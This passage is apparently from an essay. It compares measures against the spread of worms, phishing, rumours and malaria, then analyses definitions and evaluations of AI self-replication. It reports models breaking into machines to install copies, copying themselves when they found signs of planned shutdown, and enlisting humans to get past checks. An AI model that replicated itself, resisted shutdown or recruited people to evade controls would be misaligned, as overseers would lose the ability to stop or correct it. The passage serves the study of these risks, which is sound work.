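Worm authors found ways around both parts of the update. eWeek's *MyDoom Lessons* explains that the successful email worms that followed brought their own mail-sending software, so they could send mail without going through Outlook. Lemson's team had expected this. In a contest to send mail without Outlook, she wrote a working 11-line program in about ten minutes. MyDoom also travelled in .zip files, which many mail filters let through. eWeek's *MyDoom E-Mail Worm Spreading Quickly* reports that in early 2004 MessageLabs found MyDoom in one of every 12 emails, compared with one in 17 for SoBig the year before.

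It is hard to tell how many infections the update prevented, because users of existing versions had to choose to install it and worm authors were changing their methods at the same time. It probably stopped close copies of ILOVEYOU on the computers that had it, but it clearly didn't stop email worms in general.

### Letting the program run but confining it

Five days after the outbreak, Bishop proposed a different approach, in which a computer would run an attachment only inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area from which the program couldn't change system files or use other programs such as Outlook. ILOVEYOU then couldn't have reached the address book. In the formula for R, the number of new addresses would be zero, so it wouldn't matter how many people opened the letter.

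Some programs need wider access, so Bishop suggested that a trusted publisher could digitally sign them. The signature would specify what else the program was allowed to do. Unsigned programs would stay inside the sandbox.

The sandbox would also stop useful programs from working. A program that updates the computer has to change files outside the sandbox, so the user would have to download it and run it separately. An attacker could ask the user to do the same. Bishop pointed out that users of the Netscape browser already accepted similar limits on programs in web pages, but he didn't test the idea on email attachments.

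### Blocking macros in downloaded files

Melissa's method, a macro inside an Office document, remained useful to attackers for more than 20 years. Until 2022, a user who opened a downloaded document with macros typically saw a warning with a button marked "Enable content". Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office now shows a warning without that button if the file has macros and Windows has marked it as coming from the internet. To run the macros, users have to open the file's properties and tick a box.

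*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than victims, so the figure measures what attackers chose to send. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using the most common kind of macro fell from just under 70 a month to just over 21.

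The timing is odd, because Microsoft's block for that kind of macro didn't start to reach Office's main release channel until 27 July 2022. Microsoft had announced it in February, so attackers may have changed their methods in advance. The counts also depend heavily on what a few large criminal groups are doing. But the decline lasted, and by mid-2023 macros had almost disappeared from the campaigns Proofpoint observed.

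Attackers moved to other kinds of file. Over the same months of 2021 and 2022, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 per cent. Windows marked a container, such as a disk image, as coming from the internet but didn't mark the document inside it, so Office didn't block the document's macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that Microsoft fixed this in November 2022 and that major criminal groups then used disk images less. Early in 2023 several groups turned to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March, probably because Microsoft restricted those files too.

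Each of these blocks seems to have worked against the method it targeted. Attackers had to keep finding new methods, and Proofpoint found that no single one replaced macros for all of them. ClickFix lures avoid file blocking because the person types or pastes in the command.

### Training people not to click

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages attackers use to steal passwords or install software. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this kind of training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). The centre randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950. Four groups received different kinds of training when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page. Each employee received one fake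 email a month for eight months.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

Suppose that these were the opening rates for a worm that reached 50 new, vulnerable addresses from each computer:

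| Lure | R without training | R with training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Problem with a login account | 1.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Vacation policy | 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.0 |

Clicking a link isn't the same as running a program, so real values would differ. Still, training would have stopped the worm if it used the login message but made almost no difference if it used the vacation message, which an attacker could choose instead.

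The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The training also reached only employees who had just clicked. This was a median of 10 per cent in each exercise, although 56 per cent clicked at least once in the eight months. The centre's compulsory annual course didn't help noticeably either, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

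Some earlier results were worse. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), suggests that the training can leave employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues report that training in the follow-up worked no better than an email warning of the consequences of failing another test. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the reminder.

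The same company's employees were much more useful when they reported suspicious messages. Lain and colleagues found that the company could use these reports to identify new campaigns quickly, that the security staff could handle the workload and that employees kept reporting over long periods. If 100 people receive an email and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 99.4 per cent. The security staff can then remove the email from everyone else's inbox, provided they act before too many people have opened it.

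### Limiting how far one person can forward a message

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that outsiders can't read them, which makes it hard to trace and stop a false rumour. It can still limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, and by 2019 it had reduced that limit to five. The limit applies to both true and false messages, so nobody has to tell them apart.

Forwarding a message to five chats can still reach many people. A group could have 256 members at the time. Someone who forwarded a message to five full groups with no other members in common would reach 1,275 others, and R would pass 1 if more than one in 1,275 recipients did the same. Most groups were smaller, but a determined user could forward the message again.

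In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated how limits on forwarding affect the spread of messages. They joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, tracked about 784,000 distinct images, and reconstructed a network from these data. In the simulations, the limits delayed messages considerably but couldn't stop highly viral ones from spreading through public groups.

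In their epidemic model, people never lose interest and stop sharing, so the model is more likely to show a delay than a complete stop. In the real data, about 80 per cent of the images that appeared in more than one group lasted no more than two days. If people lose interest that quickly, a delay of a day or two could prevent much of the spread. However, the researchers could see only public groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

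### Bed nets

Insecticide-treated nets interrupt malaria at the mosquito step by preventing bites and killing mosquitoes. In the earlier example, halving the biting rate would reduce R₀ from 83 to about 21. If the insecticide also doubled the mosquitoes' death rate, R₀ would fall to about 4.

In 2015, Bhatt and colleagues at the Malaria Atlas Project published the best-known estimate of what nets achieved. As *Malaria mapping* explains, they combined infection surveys with maps of where people had nets, indoor spraying and effective drugs, and allowed for changes in the environment. They estimated that these measures prevented 663 million cases in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2015 (range 542 to 753 million), and attributed 68 per cent of these, or about 450 million, to nets.

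These are model estimates, based on inferring how many people would have fallen ill otherwise. *Global Fight against Malaria*, a review that repeats the figures, warns that the shares don't rank the measures by effectiveness, because they also depend on when and how widely each was used. *Malaria elimination on Hainan Island despite climate change*, which uses a later model of malaria on the Chinese island, attributes to nets 93.4 per cent of the fall in infections with one malaria parasite by 2010, but only 35.5 per cent of the fall for another.

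*The fabric of life* describes large field trials in several African countries in which wider use of nets reduced both malaria cases and deaths among children. In western Kenya, neighbouring places that hadn't received nets also benefited, because mosquitoes that die on a net can't go on to bite people nearby.

People have to hang mosquito nets and sleep under them, but unlike employees, who have to judge which emails are dangerous, they don't have to judge which mosquitoes are infected.

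### Checking who rents the computers

An AI agent that wanted to run another copy of its model could try to rent a machine. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government should have sellers of computing power verify their customers, much as banks do, keep records and report high-risk ones. The scheme would apply above a threshold, set high enough to capture the development of the most advanced models without burdening other customers. They designed it to control development, not to find copies of existing models, and it would miss many of those:

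| Who gets the machine | What an identity check would probably do |
|---|---|
| An agent with an invented name | Stop it, if the seller checks carefully |
| A real customer who rents a very large system for a model | Record it, and perhaps prompt a report |
| A real customer who rents one small machine for a model | Nothing, because the name is genuine and the purchase is below the threshold |
| A hundred such customers | Nothing, unless somebody connects their purchases |
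| A person who runs the model at home | Nothing, because there is no sale |

A lower threshold would bring the small purchases into the records, but not the customer's reason for wanting the machine. GPT-4's test on TaskRabbit involved a similar problem. The CAPTCHA was meant to ensure that a human opened the account, and a human opened it on the model's behalf.

Identity checks could still slow the spread of such copies, because an agent that could otherwise rent a machine by itself would have to find somebody willing to act as the customer. In the earlier budget, wages of 150 a month reduced R from 2 to 0.5, and paying somebody that much to sign the contract would have the same effect. If someone discovered a copy, the seller could also use the identity records to find the customer's other machines and shut them down.

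### Changing the channel or changing the person

On the whole, the evidence favours measures that change the channel through which something spreads over those that depend on each person being careful. Mosquito nets have the strongest support, while phishing training had at best a small effect in the largest trials. But these studies measured different outcomes, from malaria cases to clicks, and nobody has compared the two approaches in the same setting. The closest case is Outlook, where Microsoft replaced a failed warning with a block, but new worms got around the block too.

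A block probably works better when there are fewer other channels for spread. Malaria parasites have practically no way to travel between people except by mosquito, but malware writers can switch to another file type as soon as Microsoft announces a change. Mosquitoes can evolve resistance to an insecticide, but only over many generations.

Some warnings work well. A paragraph of warning made AI agents almost immune to "mind viruses", and they saw it every time they read a message, whereas most of the hospital's employees closed the training page within seconds.

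### When a person is a real check

A person can stop something from spreading only if they can tell what they are being asked to do. Recipients of the ILOVEYOU worm thought they were opening a letter, and a company that rents out a computer may not know that a model asked for it. People who receive a chain letter know they are being asked to pass it on, which is one reason most chain letters fail.

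Stopping spread at the human step also requires that people lose little by refusing. An employee who ignores every message about vacation policy will eventually miss a real one. A hired worker who turns down an AI's job loses the fee, and someone attached to a companion chatbot may feel they are abandoning a friend by refusing it.

A refusal stops only one copy, so even a well-informed person who can easily refuse makes little difference if many others would agree. If a model sends 100 people a request to host a copy and each has a 5 per cent chance of saying yes, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one agrees. The same arithmetic makes it very likely that somebody will report a phishing email, but in that case a single report can protect everyone.

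The software maintainer who refused an agent's code was in a stronger position, because few people can approve changes to a project. The same is true of the staff who control a closed model's weights, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can agree to run a copy.

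## Whether replication with human help counts as autonomous

Suppose an open-weight model sends 100 strangers a request to run a copy of it, and one does. The new copy would not exist without the request, but the stranger found the machine, downloaded the file and pays for the electricity. Whether this counts as autonomous replication depends on the definition, because published definitions differ on what a person may contribute.

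### The published definitions

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR, the research group formerly called ARC Evals, set out an early definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation". Under their definition, a system has this capability to the extent that it can autonomously make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights and program on new systems and improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The system doesn't have to be able to escape from its developer, because somebody else might leak or steal the weights.

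In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One of them was an AI system copying itself, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union named autonomous replication as a possible severe risk in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The World Economic Forum (2025) also gives self-replication as an example of a red line.

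Researchers who test AI systems have to decide when an attempt has succeeded, so their definitions describe the copy in more detail. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues require a running copy that works like the original and doesn't depend on it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires a complete, functional replica on other machines, as does its 2026 update by Liu, Yu and colleagues. *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from Britain's AI Security Institute, breaks replication down into separate abilities.

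| Source | Wording | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Can "autonomously do all of the following" (the four abilities) | What the system can do |
| UK AISI | "create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet" | What the system can do |
| Pan and colleagues | "with no human intervention" | Whether a person helped |
| Shanghai AI Lab; Liu and colleagues | "without human supervision" | Whether a person was overseeing it |
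| AI Seoul Summit | "without explicit human approval or permission" | Whether a person consented |
| World Economic Forum | "unauthorized self-replication" | Whether a person consented |
| IDAIS | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Whether a person consented and helped |

Help, oversight and consent don't always go together. A worker who plugs in a computer and goes home has helped but isn't overseeing anything. A researcher who only watches an agent copy itself is overseeing it but not helping. An owner who tells an agent to copy itself and then goes on holiday has consented without helping or overseeing.

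The scientists in Beijing and the ministers in Seoul used similar words but set different limits. Under the Beijing wording, an AI system should be unable to copy itself without both approval and assistance. If the holidaying owner's agent does all the work, it has approval but no assistance, so it has exceeded the scientists' limit but not the ministers'. The scientists may not have intended this, but always requiring a person to do part of the work makes some sense, because that person then has a chance to stop.

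The Beijing statement is also broader because it covers new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. It would apply to an agent that trained a different but equally capable model, whereas Pan and colleagues count only a copy of the system itself.

Pan and colleagues use "no human intervention" more narrowly than it sounds, to mean that the system works out the plan and carries it out. People can still tell it to replicate, provide the machine and install basic software there, as the researchers did. They don't discuss whether a system that hires somebody would still qualify. One could say that the worker has intervened, or that hiring the worker was part of the system's plan.

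"Supervision" could mean that somebody is watching the process or that somebody can stop it. Researchers can nearly always stop their own experiments, so under the second meaning hardly any laboratory test would count. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe autonomous replication as happening "without human control" and define a worm as a program that copies itself "without human input". That definition of a worm would again exclude ILOVEYOU.

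These differences now affect the release of new models less than they once might have. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic made the ability a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed the ability from the relevant list of thresholds. OpenAI has also moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

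### Whose consent would count

The Seoul statement requires "human approval" but doesn't specify whose. At least three people might have a claim to decide: whoever controls the weights, whoever owns the machine, and whoever gave the agent its task.

If anybody's approval were enough, a criminal who released an AI worm could supply it, and the worm's copies would, oddly, fall outside the Seoul wording. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by people and AI systems that replicate on their own initiative as the two threats their experiments bear on. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts call criminals who use AI agents the bigger concern. So it is more sensible to count only approval from somebody with the authority to give it, and the criminal has no authority over other people's computers.

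The authority to permit replication is often divided between whoever controls the model's weights and whoever owns the computer it would run on. A developer who publishes the weights agrees in advance that other people may copy them, usually on certain conditions, but this doesn't give an agent permission to install the model on a hospital's server. If the weights were stolen, a volunteer may lend the model a computer but can't permit the copying on the developer's behalf. Nor could GPT-4o's users approve its release by signing a petition, however many signed.

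Both the Beijing and Seoul statements also require approval to be "explicit". Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shop's website running whatever happens, and gives it a budget. The agent rents a server and starts a second copy of itself there in case the first one fails. The owner approved the goal and the spending but never mentioned a copy, so this probably counts as replication without explicit approval, even if the owner is happy about it afterwards.

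### What AI systems have done without help

Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, each made from an open-weight model and a program that let it use a computer. They told each system to replicate onto a machine it could already reach, but not how. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model of that size to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

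The researchers left out closed models such as OpenAI's, because a copy of the surrounding program would still depend on the company's server.

UK AISI tested the parts of replication separately. Its evaluations cover getting hold of the weights, acquiring money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running while people try to regain control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, did best of the seven models tested. It scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 evaluations, and above 50 per cent on the hardest versions of nine. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. If every try is equally likely to succeed, a model that succeeds in about 7 per cent of tries would score 50 per cent, so a high score doesn't mean that the model was reliable.

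The models were good at renting suitable machines but poor at setting up copies that would last. They also failed completely at a simulated identity check that required a photograph and a matching false document. UK AISI expected later models to do much better at this, because image generation was improving quickly.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence. They used a single prompt to instruct each agent to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, or 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 attempts, and its GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

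These percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, since somebody who wanted a worm would try to get around them, but it would be misleading for measuring what the model does when told to replicate. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, so its success rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures.

The targets were deliberately easy, each with one known kind of weakness and no other defences. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Under a definition that requires a system to copy itself, their success rates of 81 and 33 per cent don't count, but the 33 per cent achieved by a small Qwen model does, because it copied its own weights.

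In one run, that Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Each copy received the same prompt from the one before and then attacked the next machine. The researchers had rented all four machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target, and they ended the experiment after the third copy.

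That run doesn't show how often such a chain would continue. A larger Qwen model that had to start each new attacker itself produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 attempts. At that rate, each copy would have to attack more than 16 equally easy targets for R to exceed 1. At the smaller model's rate of one in three, it would have to attack more than three. Nobody has measured how many suitable targets a copy could find on the internet.

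In an Anthropic study of cheaper equipment, Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. They think small models may be only months away from replicating across household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. In their simplified tests, larger models could already complete the whole replication sequence.

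Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes one of those tests. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread a language model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. But it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, while GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server. The Llama model couldn't have repeated the process, so the devices didn't contain a replicator. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the researchers had also removed some security steps.

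A household copy might also be very slow. Fifteen television boxes, at about $55 each, together ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, a 300-token reply takes about 13 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to take days to double in number. Their forecast assumes that small models keep improving as fast as they have so far, which would bring them to the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

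Some systems can therefore complete the whole replication process without human help once somebody has told them to, at least against weak targets. The experiments had no human helpers, so they don't settle whether replication that depends on human help counts as autonomous.

### Six cases

The definitions lead to different answers even in ordinary cases. In the table, "yes" means the case counts as autonomous replication or crosses the red line. The last column shows whether the system has used one of the abilities that METR or UK AISI would test. Five of the six cases involve an open-weight model, while the persona may run on any model.

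| Case | No intervention (Pan and colleagues) | No supervision (Liu and colleagues) | No approval (AI Seoul Summit) | No approval or no assistance (IDAIS) | Tested ability (Kinniment and colleagues; UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner orders a copy, and the agent does all the work | Yes | Yes, unless the owner oversees it | No | Yes, because nobody assisted | Yes |
| Users share a persona | No, the model isn't copied | No | No | No | No |
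| People download a useful model | No | No | No | No | No |
| The model pays a worker, who knows the truth, to set up a copy on the worker's own computer | No, if hired work is intervention | Depends on whether the worker oversees it | No, if the worker's approval is enough | No, if the worker's approval is enough | Partly: it paid for computing power but didn't install the copy |
| The same worker believes the program is an ordinary website | No, if hired work is intervention | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, because nobody approved | Partly, as above |
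| An agent rents a server and copies itself there, unasked | Yes, unless the rental company's work is intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under all of the definitions, a useful model's popularity isn't enough to make its replication autonomous. The definitions apply to AI systems, not the characters those systems play, so they also exclude a persona, however many people pass it on.

The two hired workers show the difference between help and consent most clearly. Both do the same work on the same computer for the same pay, but the second was lied to and never agreed to host a model. The two cases are therefore the same if the test is whether a person helped, but different if the test is whether that person consented.

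The agent that rents a server is the easiest case to call autonomous. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that sets up new copies of itself through a cloud service and carries on "without human intervention", but the cloud company's staff still have to install and repair the machines and keep the power on.

### Reasons to count copying with human help

Every replicator depends on its surroundings, as malaria parasites depend on mosquitoes. If a cell's machinery can be part of a virus's environment, a person who helps an AI model replicate could be part of the model's environment.

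The tests of autonomous replication already accept a lot of human work. UK AISI treats opening an Amazon cloud account as something the AI does for itself. It also gives models credit for persuading simulated people to send them money. For one of METR's tasks, counting the dogs in a picture, Kinniment and colleagues expected an agent to succeed by finding suitable software or by "delegating the task to humans". In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying them from its own machine, so it relied on the people who had published the model and those who ran the site.

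If renting a machine from a company is the agent's own act, paying a freelancer to set one up seems to be one too. One possible difference is that the freelancer decides whether to help make this particular copy, while the company's staff make no such decision and would do the same work for any customer. That may be a good reason to treat the freelancer differently if they know what the machine is for. But a deceived freelancer hasn't decided to copy a model, and is in much the same position as the technician who replaces a broken fan in the data centre.

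Leaving out human help could also make a system look safer than it is. UK AISI reasons that a model probably can't replicate autonomously if it can't do every task in the evaluations, which is useful evidence about a model acting alone. But models failed the identity checks, and UK AISI concludes from this that they would face serious barriers to ordinary financial services "without human enablers". One accomplice with a real passport could get a model past those checks, and its other abilities would then matter a great deal.

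Testers could measure how much human help a model needs, which a simple pass or fail doesn't show. They could repeat the failed tasks with a simulated person who is willing to do one specified thing, such as pass an identity check, and count how many more systems then complete the whole process. They could also vary how often the person agrees.

Human help also doesn't change the basic calculation of whether defenders can get rid of the copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that replication lets an agent persist in practice when new copies appear faster than defenders remove them. If each copy leads to two new ones a month and lasts a month on average before defenders remove it, R is 2, whether or not a volunteer sets up every copy.

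However, helpers can affect both rates. A host who regrets hosting a copy can shorten its life by switching the machine off, while a devoted host may hide the copy from investigators and restart it after they shut it down.

### Reasons not to count it

A copy that needs a willing host can fail because that person refuses or later changes their mind. Air and colleagues worry about agents that spread by themselves, because defenders can't contain them at one point and have to disable every copy. If every copy has a known host, a court can order the hosts to turn off their machines, and most will probably obey. If an agent is running on a stolen machine, the only person the court can order is the owner, who may not know the copy is there.

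But refusals matter much less when a model can ask a great many people, so the argument supports treating the need for human help as a possible limit on spread, but not assuming that it will be an effective one.

A loose definition also includes far too much. If an AI system replicates itself whenever its features lead people to make more copies, then so do a popular web browser, a spreadsheet program and a seedless banana. Calling these things active replicators can help explain why some spread more than others, but self-replication is not a useful warning sign if every successful product meets the definition.

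A definition of autonomous replication that requires the software to request copies, or to pay for them, is still too broad. Many phone apps prompt users to invite friends, and some offer a reward for each friend who joins. People install new copies in response, but hardly anyone would call the app autonomous, because a marketing department designed the scheme and can end it.

A test can also give the AI credit for other people's work. A person who downloads, installs and pays for a model can make even the weakest one "replicate", so a test that allowed unlimited help would measure only the helper's abilities. ARC Evals ran into this problem when a researcher gave GPT-4 a hint during the TaskRabbit test. To compare models fairly, testers have to decide in advance what the helpers will do.

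Calling replication autonomous can also misplace responsibility. If somebody deliberately releases an AI worm, the term may make it sound as if the AI decided to escape. The experts who spoke to Live Science made a similar point when they warned about criminals rather than machines running wild. But a person can be responsible for starting something that nobody can then control, as someone who writes an ordinary computer worm is.

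### A test based on who starts it and who agrees

These arguments suggest a middle view, in which replication with human help counts as autonomous if the AI system starts and directs the copying and nobody with the authority to approve it has done so.

On this view, replication doesn't count as autonomous when the owner orders a copy, because the owner has agreed to it. The persona and the useful model don't count either, because people start the copying. The case of the worker who knows the truth doesn't count, because the worker is entitled to decide what runs on their own computer and the developer has already let others copy the weights. The case of the deceived worker does count, because the model arranged the copying and the worker agreed to something else. An agent that rents a server without being asked also counts, unless its operator has approved the copy.

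This view treats the deceived worker like the staff of a data centre, which fits the strongest argument for counting human help. It excludes browsers and phone apps, because their makers started the copying and their users agreed to it. It also separates autonomous replication from theft, because when a spy steals a closed model and runs it at home without anyone's permission, the model didn't start the copying.

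A definition that excludes copying the hosts agreed to fails badly if a model spreads honestly. Suppose each copy persuades two people to run it, tells them everything and runs only on their own computers. R is 2, so the number of copies keeps growing, but none of this copying counts as autonomous because every host has agreed to it. The copies might even be harder to remove than those of a deceitful model, because the hosts would want to keep them. Some GPT-4o users, for example, objected strongly to losing that model.

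One could reply that society as a whole is entitled to decide about replication on this scale, and that the hosts can't agree on everyone's behalf. A government could require permission for each copy, and any unlicensed copying the model arranged would then count as autonomous replication. But the same behavior by the same model would then be autonomous replication in one country and not in another.

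A criminal starts the worm, so the first copy doesn't count as autonomous, even though the owners of the infected computers never agreed to it. Later copies might count, because earlier copies start them. In Palisade's run across four countries, though, every copy was following a prompt that a person had written, and it isn't clear whether each copy started the next attack or the researchers started them all at once.

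One option is to drop the requirement that the AI starts the copying and consider only who directs it. The criminal's worm would then count from the first copy. So would an employee's agent that copies a model onto the company's servers without permission because the employee told it to. This second case looks more like a person breaking the rules with a powerful tool. Whether to include it depends on whether the definition is meant to identify AI systems that disobey people or copies that people can't easily control.

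Direction is also a matter of degree. A companion chatbot might say it fears being switched off. Its user suggests running a model at home, the chatbot explains which computer to buy, and the user later improves the set-up and recommends it to friends. Each of them started part of the process. Many people who saved personas were in a similar position. The chatbot often suggested the move, but the user had their own reasons for making it.

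There is also no clear line between a worker who knows the truth and one who doesn't. A worker might know that they are installing a language model but not that a language model hired them, or know both but not that the copy will try to recruit other people. Somebody who believes that a chatbot is conscious and in danger may agree very willingly because of a claim that nobody can check. Knowing only the program's name is too little for consent, but if consent required complete information, almost no one would be consenting to any software.

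Laboratory tests can't produce a clear case under the middle view, because the researchers who own the machines have agreed to the experiment. The tests can only measure a system's ability to replicate and its inclination to do so when nobody has asked it to. In scenarios built by Pan and colleagues, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people planned to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself without being explicitly told to. Air and colleagues cite another study in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. In a stricter test, researchers would tell the system not to copy itself, then see whether it tried to get somebody to help.

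Investigators would have trouble applying the test outside a laboratory. A copy on a rented server looks the same whether an agent chose to put it there or a customer told it to. They would need the agent's records, the customer's account and possibly an interview with whoever set up the machine. Somebody who released a worm on purpose would have good reason to say the AI did it alone.
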